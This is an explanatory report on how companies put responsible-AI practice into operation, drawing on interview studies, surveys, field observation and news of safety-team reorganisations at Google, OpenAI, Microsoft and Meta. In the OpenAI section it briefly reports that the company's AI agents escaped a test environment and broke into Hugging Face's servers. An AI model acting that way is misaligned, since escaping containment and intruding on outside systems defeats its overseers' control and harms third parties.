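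Formal training concentrated on computing fairness metrics, practising with toolkits and model cards, and going through the company's own review process. Engineers were comfortable with this material, and educators could easily mark it. One educator had learners reproduce a method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The educator worried that learners would conclude that linear algebra could solve gender bias, but thought they might not care about the problem at all without the exercise.

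Teaching the principles themselves was no easier. At one company, employees told an educator's colleague that they had heard of the AI principles, but they could not name any.

Practitioners and educators both wanted more teaching about people and society: how systems have harmed particular communities, how to work with those communities, and how to raise a concern with a manager. Educators thought small live classes suited these topics best, because learners could argue and ask questions. Their employers wanted to train many staff quickly, so the educators produced self-study courses, five-minute videos, and an exercise that took less than an hour and needed little preparation. Some educators lost the time for teaching when their companies reorganised, and others lost their jobs.

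Practitioners added to this pressure from employers by asking for short, prescriptive instructions. One educator often heard requests along the lines of "just tell me what the thing is so that I can do it." Such requests are reasonable when a compulsory review is coming up. The educators answered that the right course depends on the product, its users and how much risk the company's executives will accept. They may be right that discussion prepares people better for such choices than a video does, but Madaio and colleagues did not test what people learned from either.

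### One charter for more than 50 business units

Principles have less influence on decisions when the people who write them have little control over those who apply them. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The team, from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH, interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents.

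The multinational had a charter with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Each unit had to work out how to comply, and headquarters was still developing a way to check compliance. Some units added fairness metrics to their model tests, while others measured only performance. The charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local champions.

Technical teams often could not find out which metrics mattered for a particular product. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and if a system caused problems after launch, the unit might deal with them without telling the rest of the group. These were bigger problems than any shortage of documents or software. The teams already had the charter and tools for measuring fairness and explaining a model's results, including some the group had built itself.

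Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that the corporate group set minimum requirements for every unit, including model documentation, a way to identify high-risk uses, and defined roles. A central team would supply tools and training, and the units would decide how to apply them and would report incidents. This seems sensible for a company whose shops and hotels face different laws and risks. But nobody has tested the arrangement, and the researchers saw no code or system data, so they could not tell whether the units with fairness metrics had fairer products.

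### Advice on involving affected people

Company practice can also differ from guidance whose aims are fairly clear. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the United Nations and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of these organisations recommended involving stakeholders to give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on and interviewed ten of them.

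Companies involved outsiders mainly to build something customers would buy. Of the respondents, 58% cited understanding stakeholders' needs as a reason, and 11% cited giving power to the people a system affects. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who were not users, but only 11% had involved them.

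Companies mostly brought in outsiders to test prototypes or ease of use after management had chosen the system's purpose, which limited what the outsiders could change. None of the ten interviewees had worked out that purpose with users or other affected people. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management would respond only to bad press that threatened the company's figures.

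Kallina and colleagues also report that respondents were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. However, only about five respondents had involved the public at all, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The survey also did not establish whether respondents had read any of the 56 documents, so the mismatch it found between advice and practice could arise because companies reject the advice or because they have never seen it.

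### Would better guidance be enough?

Practitioners keep asking for clearer guidance, which would solve some of their problems. A company can tell its lending teams which groups to compare, which harms to look for and which metric to report. Such guidance would have answered the question the multinational's teams were stuck on. The company can also set a limit on the gap between groups, if it accepts that some teams will try to game the limit.

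A document can name the person who may stop a launch, but this means little unless executives back that person when a launch is at stake. A participant in the 2020 workshops had seen this with accessibility, which means making software usable for people with disabilities. Reviewers had a clear checklist, but for a while teams would not hold back a product over accessibility problems, though later they did. Another participant called it "magic" when their chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, because someone in authority had finally said it. Even so, the participant could only write a list of questions, publicise it and hope that leaders would get people to use it.

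*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) identifies four common barriers in the research literature: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the habit of treating a system as separate modules in a supply chain, and organisational culture. Training might change the belief, but a better manual seems unlikely to give anyone power to act. Ruster argues that technical approaches are too narrow for barriers that run through a whole organisation. The paper is a literature review, so it summarises evidence of the kind described here and does not test it independently.

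Guidance may still help people gain authority. Kallina and colleagues cite work by Yildirim and colleagues in which practitioners used guidance documents to win support from management, because the documents set out concrete steps. How much guidance helps is unknown, because none of these studies gave clearer guidance to some teams and compared their products with those of other teams. Staff can also ignore even a well-made template.

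Kallina and colleagues want both clearer guidance and legal pressure. The 28% of their respondents who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that reason second in importance among those they had selected. The researchers suggest a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, requiring companies to report how they agreed the system's purpose with the people affected. Inspectors would need to verify when those conversations took place, because a company could otherwise choose the purpose first and consult people afterwards.

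## Surveys and repeated studies: how common the barriers are

Researchers have estimated how common these barriers are by counting the studies that report each one, surveying hundreds of companies and, in a few cases, asking again several years later.

### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed study published since 2018 in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people doing AI work in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer-science databases. They also searched broader databases such as PubMed, but checked only the first 300 results for each search because there were too many to read. They then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They left out studies that covered only public agencies, universities or crowdworkers, and papers that presented a tool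 without asking practitioners about it. The search ended in August 2025 with 161 papers, the earliest from 2019.

Most of these papers rely on what people told researchers. About two-thirds use interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three use contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

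More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 describe guidance or tools that are too abstract for real projects.

### Why a count of papers is not a rate among companies

A paper can be among the 120 out of 161 because a few of its participants described the problem, and researchers who interview more people are more likely to meet someone who does. The resulting 75% is a share of papers, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect RAI.

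Suppose that only one company in ten neglected RAI, and that researchers interviewed one person from each of 27 randomly chosen companies. The chance that none of them worked for a neglectful company would be 0.9^27, or about 6%, so about 94% of such studies would include at least one person with a complaint. A fairly rare problem could therefore appear in a very high number of papers.

In real studies, unlike in this example, participants are volunteers, and many work for the same few large companies, so one company's habits can appear in a dozen papers and inflate the count. The count can also be too low, because a paper on the pay of data annotators may never mention priorities, even if the companies in it gave RAI no time at all. Still, the count shows that researchers have kept finding the problem for six years, using different methods and talking to people in different jobs.

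### Older and newer studies compared

Deng and colleagues also compared older and newer papers. In those up to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Few had heard of fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360. Besides the growth in specialised jobs, studies from 2023 onwards report that more participants could explain why RAI mattered and that some used toolkits routinely or had adapted them to their own products.

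The same recent studies still describe badly understaffed RAI teams working to other people's schedules. In two of them, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias tests. Teams can be understaffed even when their companies have made real progress. If a company goes from two RAI specialists to six while growing from 200 engineers to 900, each specialist has 150 engineers to cover instead of 100.

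Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in who takes part in the studies. Once companies create RAI posts, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, and fairness specialists will know the fairness toolkits. Interviews with them cannot show whether ordinary developers now behave differently from those in 2019. To find that out, researchers need to repeat the same questions or return to the same people.

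### Repeating a survey

In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) repeated a 2019 survey of 267 practitioners about fairness in their work. Oldfield advertised the new version to more than 2,000 people and approached over 100 directly, but only 21 responded. Of these, 45% prioritised fairness, a larger share than in 2019, while 40% prioritised it moderately or a little and 10% did not prioritise it at all. But a smaller share than in 2019 considered fairness when collecting data, and the share with a metric for monitoring it was still about 30%.

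Deng and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of growing awareness and quote a line about "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". Oldfield wrote only that the results "could indicate" such a move, and added that companies' main reasons were to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The survey answers don't fit that explanation very well, since 95% wanted to improve their products, while 68% wanted to avoid legal violations, 60% cited ethical responsibility and 58% wanted to avoid a publicity disaster.

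The 45% figure is based on 21 answers, so its margin of error would be about 21 percentage points even in a random sample. Oldfield ran no statistical tests. Half of the respondents worked for firms with fewer than 250 employees, while the 2019 survey had reached many people at very large ones. The journal received the paper in September 2022, so the answers also predate the period in which Deng and colleagues see most of the progress.

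The survey's most informative result may be that some practitioners refused to take it because their employers might disapprove, but answered similar questions when Oldfield included them in a more general survey about AI. Oldfield concluded that new regulation had left practitioners with "indecision and overwhelm", and titled a later blog post *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (2023).

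### Interviewing the same people twice

*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. It examines moral ambivalence, in which a developer sees reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. According to Deng and colleagues, Vaast spoke to the same 26 practitioners in both years. These practitioners, whether they had much or little experience of responsible AI, thought that people treated AI ethics as a more important issue in 2023 than in 2020.

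Both rounds covered the same 26 developers, so new recruits cannot explain the difference. It could reflect experience, since the developers were three years further into their careers and may have sat in more meetings where ethics comes up. It could also reflect the release of ChatGPT before the second round, when the risks of AI were in the news almost daily. The developers were reporting a change in attitudes, which does not necessarily give anyone more time or authority. Deng and colleagues list Vaast's study among those in which practitioners feared that RAI procedures were turning into box-ticking.

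### What executives report

Surveys of companies have much larger samples, but senior managers usually answer them. One person has to answer for thousands of colleagues, and researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire alone whether the answer is true.

In *Doing versus Saying*, Bughin (2024) used responses from more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe to examine how far large firms had put a range of RAI practices into operation. Only a "fringe" of firms applied RAI extensively. Social pressure was associated with designing RAI measures, which Bughin calls "saying", while competitive pressure was associated with carrying them out. If that holds generally, the bad press that practitioners use to persuade their managers may produce more policies than product changes. But these associations don't establish cause. Firms with good data and skilled staff also got further with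 RAI, so some may simply have been better at running any AI project.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* reports on a survey of 1,000 companies that researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture ran in February and March 2024. All the respondents were top executives who could see how their company made responsible-AI decisions. The researchers excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million and looked for ones that had already identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so the sample leans towards companies with a reason to act.

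The researchers gave each company two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score averages eight components, such as risk assessment and procurement, each rated in steps of 25. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as bias mitigation. A safeguard scores 100 if it is fully in operation and 0 if it is still being introduced. The scores are grouped into five levels, from "initial" (12.5 or less) to "optimized" (above 87.5).

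The operational score is flawed because it covers only the risks that the executive considered relevant, so a company with more safeguards can score lower. Suppose one lender's executive names privacy and security, for which the questionnaire lists six safeguards, and the lender has all six in place. It scores 100. A second lender has the same six, but its executive also names fairness, which adds another six, and the lender has only three of those in place. It scores 75 and is placed one level lower.

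The researchers found considerable progress but also gaps between planning responsible-AI measures and carrying them out. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) states that "no company is fully mature today".

### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

The best recent figures come from a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran with the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* compares business leaders' answers from 2024 and 2025. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, the second round ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations, with respondents who had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment.

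| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no RAI policies | 24% | 11% |
| No department has main responsibility for AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| Obstacle: gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Obstacle: limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Obstacle: resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Obstacle: lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |
| Fairness is a relevant risk | 34% | 30% |
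| The company actively reduces fairness risks | 29% | 22% |
| The company actively reduces the risk of inaccurate output | 55% | 71% |

With 500 respondents, chance can move a figure by about four points in either direction, so the small fall in "lack of executive support" could be due to chance. The fall in the share of companies without policies is much too large for chance to explain, but McKinsey measured it indirectly, by asking what effect RAI policies had had and including "have not implemented" as a possible answer.

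Companies paid less attention to fairness while more of them adopted policies. They may be putting their effort into accuracy and security, where failures directly lose them customers. That would fit what practitioners say about commercial arguments for RAI. Deng and colleagues cite four surveys in which practitioners ranked RAI values, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness ranked high in the surveys from 2022 and 2023 and lower in those from 2024 and 2025. The samples differ too much to establish a trend, but the surveys give no reason to dismiss McKinsey's figures as a fluke.

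McKinsey also rates each company's RAI practices from 1 to 4, where level 2 means that a company is still building the practices into its work. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. Companies that had given clear responsibility for RAI to a specialised AI governance role or an internal audit and ethics team averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly accountable. Governance is one of the five things McKinsey rates, so naming someone probably raises the score by itself, which makes the gap weaker evidence for doing so. Companies that spent at least $25 million on RAI also had higher scores and earned more from AI, but the biggest companies are the most likely to spend that much, and their size could explain both results.

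The survey found that the share of organisations giving main responsibility for AI governance to a specialised role rose from 14% to 17%. This differs from Stanford HAI's summary, which says that such roles "grew 17%".

Other surveys had broadly similar results. In a survey of 1,093 executives by the Boston Consulting Group and *MIT Sloan Management Review* (BCG, 2022), 52% of companies had some RAI activity, mostly on a small scale. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, concludes that many are trying out AI faster than they are setting up accountability and oversight for it.

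### Why executives and practitioners give different accounts

Lack of executive support was the least cited of the named obstacles in McKinsey's survey, at 14%, while more than 120 papers report that companies give RAI low priority. Part of this gap comes from wording. Almost half of McKinsey's respondents cited limited resources or budget, and an executive who doesn't fund a fairness test can call that a budget constraint, while the practitioner who wanted to run it will call it a lack of support.

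The two groups also see different things. At the multinational with more than 50 business units, an executive could say that the company had RAI principles, an engineer in a unit that measured only performance could say that they changed nothing, and both would be telling the truth. Questions about policies and committees show what headquarters has set up, while interviews show how much of it reached a particular project.

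Executives may also overstate executive support, since they are rating themselves. BCG's *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* reports that 55% of organisations rated their RAI programmes as more advanced than they were. However, BCG, McKinsey and Accenture all sell advice on AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding that companies have started this work but need help to finish it.

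The interviews are also skewed, towards large technology companies and people frustrated enough to volunteer, so they are not grounds for dismissing the surveys as public relations. Practitioners who fill in questionnaires agree with the executives on one point. Deng and colleagues cite six publications to support the view that lack of knowledge and training is often the top obstacle. The difference between survey and interview findings may therefore come partly from the method. A survey respondent can tick "training" and move on, while an interviewer will ask why nobody had any and may hear that the team never got the time.

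None of these surveys ran the obvious test, which would be to put the same questions to executives and practitioners in the same companies and then check a few products.

### Asia, generative AI and the frontier laboratories

Only nine of the 161 papers include participants from Asia. American participants dominate, although Deng and colleagues give the share of papers with US participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

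The evidence from Asia is sparse and contradictory. Several of the studies describe technically trained staff who were enthusiastic about progress and played down RAI, often in companies that put innovation first. One, by Di (2023), compared technology workers in the United States and China. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese were more hopeful and thought it could narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this as low awareness of RAI, but it could also be a different judgement about which inequalities matter most and how technology affects them. In McKinsey's survey, companies in Asia and the Pacific had the highest average score of any region, 2.5, but no respondents were from China. Stanford HAI counted 812 papers on responsible AI from China at six leading conferences in 2025, against 394 from the United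 States, but such papers are little evidence of how product teams in China decide whether to launch.

Most of the 161 papers also concern systems that sort or predict, like the lender's model, rather than the generative AI that companies now build into their products. Some barriers, such as launch deadlines, probably apply to generative AI too, but fairness is harder to measure. The lender can count wrongful rejections in each age group, but practitioners working on generative AI told researchers that they struggled even to define a fair output when a system can produce almost anything and nobody knows in advance whom it will affect.

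Responsibility is also more divided between companies. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may know little about how that firm designed it, while the firm that made the model may never see the product's user data. Testing for bias can require both kinds of information. Few studies in the review examine how companies divide this work.

Deng and colleagues say researchers should next study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed of the work and the stakes may create problems that older technology companies do not have. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what these laboratories publish. Stanford HAI checked which test results the developers of seven leading models had reported. Nearly all reported results on common tests of general ability, but most entries for nine tests of safety and responsible AI were blank, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had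 results on more than two. Stanford HAI notes that the laboratories also run internal tests, so the blanks are weak evidence of how much time or authority their RAI staff have.

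## Inside companies: field observation and reported reorganisations

Unlike an interviewer, someone who sits in on a company's meetings can notice when a subject never comes up.

### Twenty-two hours in one organisation

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University worked with a technology organisation that wanted to bring responsible AI (RAI) into all its projects. A governance team ran the RAI programme. Between April and November 2023, the researchers observed three of that team's meetings, eight project team meetings, and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also spoke informally with two developers and interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists. The observation totalled about 22 hours.

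The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but came to think these were not the main problem. The governance team had already written templates and training modules and broken the work into steps. It also coached data scientists, answered their questions and followed their progress. The data scientists still did only the minimum, and only when their own managers asked for it.

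One practitioner filling in a template about a system's design traced the data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the RAI assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. Another team completed the templates only after doing the work, to show clients that it had complied. A client reading those documents could easily assume that they had influenced the work.

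Project teams sometimes invited the governance team to their meetings. RAI came up once, in passing, and the teams treated it as a small risk compared with missing a client's deadline. After several meetings the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, who immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect, though they acknowledge this is a guess, that practitioners have learned from news stories to associate RAI with race and gender, so a project involving neither seems safe even if it threatens someone's privacy. They don't report assessing the project themselves, so the data scientist may have been right.

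The indifference observed in these meetings is more convincing than indifference reported in an interview, because people tend to behave better when someone is watching, especially someone the governance team has brought in to help. But the researchers saw little of the work between meetings, when a data scientist might have mentioned a problem to a colleague. They could not make recordings and relied on notes. They also studied a single organisation with client deadlines, which may neglect RAI for different reasons than a company that sets its own release dates.

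Many of the RAI practitioners in the interview studies lacked authority and staff, but this governance team had little effect on the projects even with the organisation's support and outside help. Data scientists filled in forms when a manager asked them directly, which suggests that authority matters, but the request did not get them to think about the questions.

### How a business goal becomes a data-science problem

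Even a carefully completed fairness section usually describes a model whose purpose the team has already decided. Samir Passi worked as a data scientist at a large US technology company for six months in 2017 and studied how teams make that decision. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draw on this fieldwork.

Passi and Barocas follow a project for a business that collected the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these details to car dealers as "leads". The business wanted to sell better leads, but its data did not record whether a lead was good, so the team needed a substitute that a model could predict. The team considered predicting which people the dealers would finance, but could not get enough usable data about the dealers' decisions. It turned instead to predicting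 whether a person's credit score was above a cut-off.

Passi and Barocas found that such choices were negotiable and that people rarely made them with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The available data and business needs mattered more. Yet the two versions of the car-finance problem could harm different people. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would learn any prejudice in those decisions. A model that predicts credit scores would disadvantage people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants, even if a dealer would have gladly lent to them. A fairness metric computed at the end would measure errors in predicting the team's chosen target, but would not show who would have done better under the other one.

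The lender in the earlier example has a similar choice. Its model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, which could mean paying back the whole loan by the end of its term or missing no payment in the first year. The second definition is tempting because it lets the data scientists use much more recent loans, but it would count against a seasonal worker who falls behind every winter and catches up every summer. The data scientists might settle this in ten minutes, without anyone thinking of it as an RAI decision.

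Passi and Jackson describe a related negotiation over whether to trust a model's results. Business staff compared the results with what they already believed about their customers and asked what the numbers meant for the business, instead of simply accepting the data scientists' accuracy figure. The two groups then had to agree on what was good enough, and fairness counts in such a discussion only if someone raises it.

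As an employee, Passi could observe the informal conversations that the Carnegie Mellon researchers mostly missed. But Passi also took part in the work and may have influenced it. The fieldwork took place at one company, before most technology companies had an RAI programme, so it cannot show whether such a programme would have changed the choice of target.

### Evidence about the teams themselves

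Outsiders learn about responsible-AI teams at the largest AI companies mainly from news reports, which rely on leaked emails, company announcements and employees who ask for anonymity. These sources can establish that a team has a new boss or has lost half its members, but they seldom show whether its work got worse. To find that out, someone would have to compare what the team tested, what it found and how often it delayed a launch before and after the change.

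News coverage also gives a skewed picture of how common closures are, because reporters write about companies that close their ethics teams but not about those that keep them. Unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to contact a reporter, and companies describe nearly every reorganisation as an improvement.

### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

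Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears that the team would be less able to detect threats. Google planned the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). These accounts all appeared in August, so they record what staff expected to happen.

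In July, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, had told Axios that Google would not launch a model that reached a "critical capability level" without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Google can keep that promise only if its testers can examine each model thoroughly and in time to act. The worry about access is that people in another division may hear about a model later or get fewer technical details.

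The move's effect on the team's independence is harder to judge. Lobbyists want governments to think well of the company, so a tester in the same division may feel pressure to play down a danger. But a tester inside DeepMind works for the organisation that wants to release the model. Banks keep risk managers separate from traders for a similar reason. The move could make the team more independent of the people who build the models if global affairs is willing to delay a launch on the team's advice.

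In April 2024, Google gave nearly the opposite reason for a reorganisation, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in its research division would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined a central trust and safety group, where Google was putting more money into testing. If closeness to the models was valuable in 2024, Google presumably lost some of that benefit in 2026, though different people may have moved each time and a company can have good reasons for both arrangements.

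*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google's global affairs division had already taken in an ethics team in 2022, when RESIN, a group that reviewed the company's work for ethical problems, moved into the division's compliance unit. Google said the move would centralise governance across its products. Some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users, and a later restructuring of RESIN added to employees' concerns.

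Timnit Gebru, the first author of the datasheets paper, left Google in December 2020 after executives demanded that she retract a critical research paper or remove Google authors' names from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Fortune (2021) reports that Google then reorganised its AI ethics researchers, and that the executive whom employees had criticised for dismissing Gebru would no longer oversee them.

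The 2026 move may have had little to do with how Google viewed the responsibility team's work. Google had announced wider changes at DeepMind on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, and three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was gradually losing its independence and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. If they are right, the team's move may have been part of a general centralisation.

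### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

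The two accounts differ less than this suggests. According to the *Financial Times*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Whether a team still exists when its members' subjects have separate leaders is partly a matter of definition.

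OpenAI gave "streamlining" as its reason, as Dent (2026) also reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. TNW suggests that safety might have counted as a side quest, but cites no statement by OpenAI to that effect.

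There is little evidence of what current staff thought. The *Financial Times* found that repeated reshuffles had frustrated them, but this does not show that they objected to this one. The sharpest criticism came from Jan Leike, who had led an earlier OpenAI safety team and left in 2024. He said the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products".

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, because engineers may never read a central risk team's warnings, and specialists who work next to the engineers may find problems sooner. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. If a model is fairly good at both hacking and biology, neither specialist may be alarmed, even though the model might be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there. According to OpenAI's description, Jain would have to notice the combination.

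The report was more alarming because OpenAI had revealed only in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Yet in early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company considered critical. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still delay a model, but the company did not say who had made the decision, so the delay is little evidence of how much influence the former Preparedness staff had.

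Preparedness was not the first safety-related team that OpenAI had reorganised.

| Team | Purpose | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI that is more intelligent than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Other teams do some of the research |
| AGI readiness | Prepare OpenAI and society for AI with broadly human abilities | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 | Other teams do some of the research |
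| Mission alignment | Promote the company's mission of making such AI benefit everyone | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | All seven members moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design safeguards | The *Financial Times* reported its closure in July 2026; OpenAI denies it | Separate leaders cover separate risks |

The information on mission alignment comes from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI tests models. The statement about the first two teams comes from court testimony by Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, summarised in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The word "some" does not specify how much of the research OpenAI dropped.

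In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

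OpenAI did not publicly explain what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The three also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong may tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

### Earlier cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

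Twitter made the most complete cut, dismissing nearly all of a team that had studied the fairness of its algorithms and published some of the results. The dismissals came in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. They were part of a round of layoffs that removed about half of Twitter's staff, so they do not show that Musk singled the team out.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had been adding responsible-AI staff to product teams. Former members of the closed team said their job had been to show designers and engineers how to apply those rules to a product.

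Meta disbanded a responsible innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, where they would be closer to the products. Such a move can bring RAI practitioners into a project early, which many of them want, but it can also leave them working for a manager whose main goal is to launch the product.

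### Teams that grew

Companies have also created RAI teams and added staff to them. The Preparedness team, for example, came out of a reorganisation in 2023. After OpenAI's head of trust and safety left, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). One worked on the safe release of models, Superalignment worked on more advanced AI, and Preparedness carried out safety assessments. At the time, the change could have been described as either the end of the trust and safety division or the start of three safety teams.

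DeepMind set up an AI Safety and Alignment organisation in early 2024. *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes how a new team, focused on the safety of AI with broadly human abilities, joined an existing research group. The organisation was also to work on more immediate problems, such as bad medical advice and the amplification of bias. Its head, Anca Dragan, continued to run a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

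Headcounts would be a better guide than team names, but companies rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI covers people who work on guardrails, evaluations, training methods, investigations and the document that sets out how models should behave. It cannot show whether OpenAI's safety staff grew or shrank without an earlier figure covering the same jobs.

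Microsoft reported in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350. The growth followed the closure of its ethics and society team. Only a little over half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time, so the total depends partly on how much of this work someone with another job had to do before Microsoft counted them.

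## How to trace an unfair result to its cause

A team can measure a disparity, and even reduce it, without finding its root cause. It can reduce the disparity by adjusting the results, for example by setting a lower cut-off for the group that does worse. Finding the root cause takes more work because the team has to show that changing a particular step would remove the disparity.

### Measuring the gap

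Suppose a second lender tests its loan model on past borrowers from two groups, A and B. All of them repaid, so every rejection would be a mistake. Each group's rate of wrongful rejections, or false-rejection rate, is:

false-rejection rate = creditworthy members rejected ÷ all creditworthy members

The model would reject 1,000 of the 10,000 creditworthy people in group A (10%) and 352 of the 1,600 in group B (22%). The gap is the difference between these rates:

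gap = rate in B − rate in A = 22% − 10% = 12 percentage points

Another sample of borrowers would give a slightly different gap. With samples this large, the lender can compute a 95% interval, where p is a group's false-rejection rate and n is the number of its creditworthy members:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

The square root is 0.0108, so the interval is 12 ± 2.1 points, or about 9.9 to 14.1. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses the same approximation. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If the lender had tested only 100 people from group B and found the same rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 20 points.

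As with the first lender, the test leaves out everyone who was refused a loan in the past. Blattner and Nelson faced this problem with US mortgages in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) and checked whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

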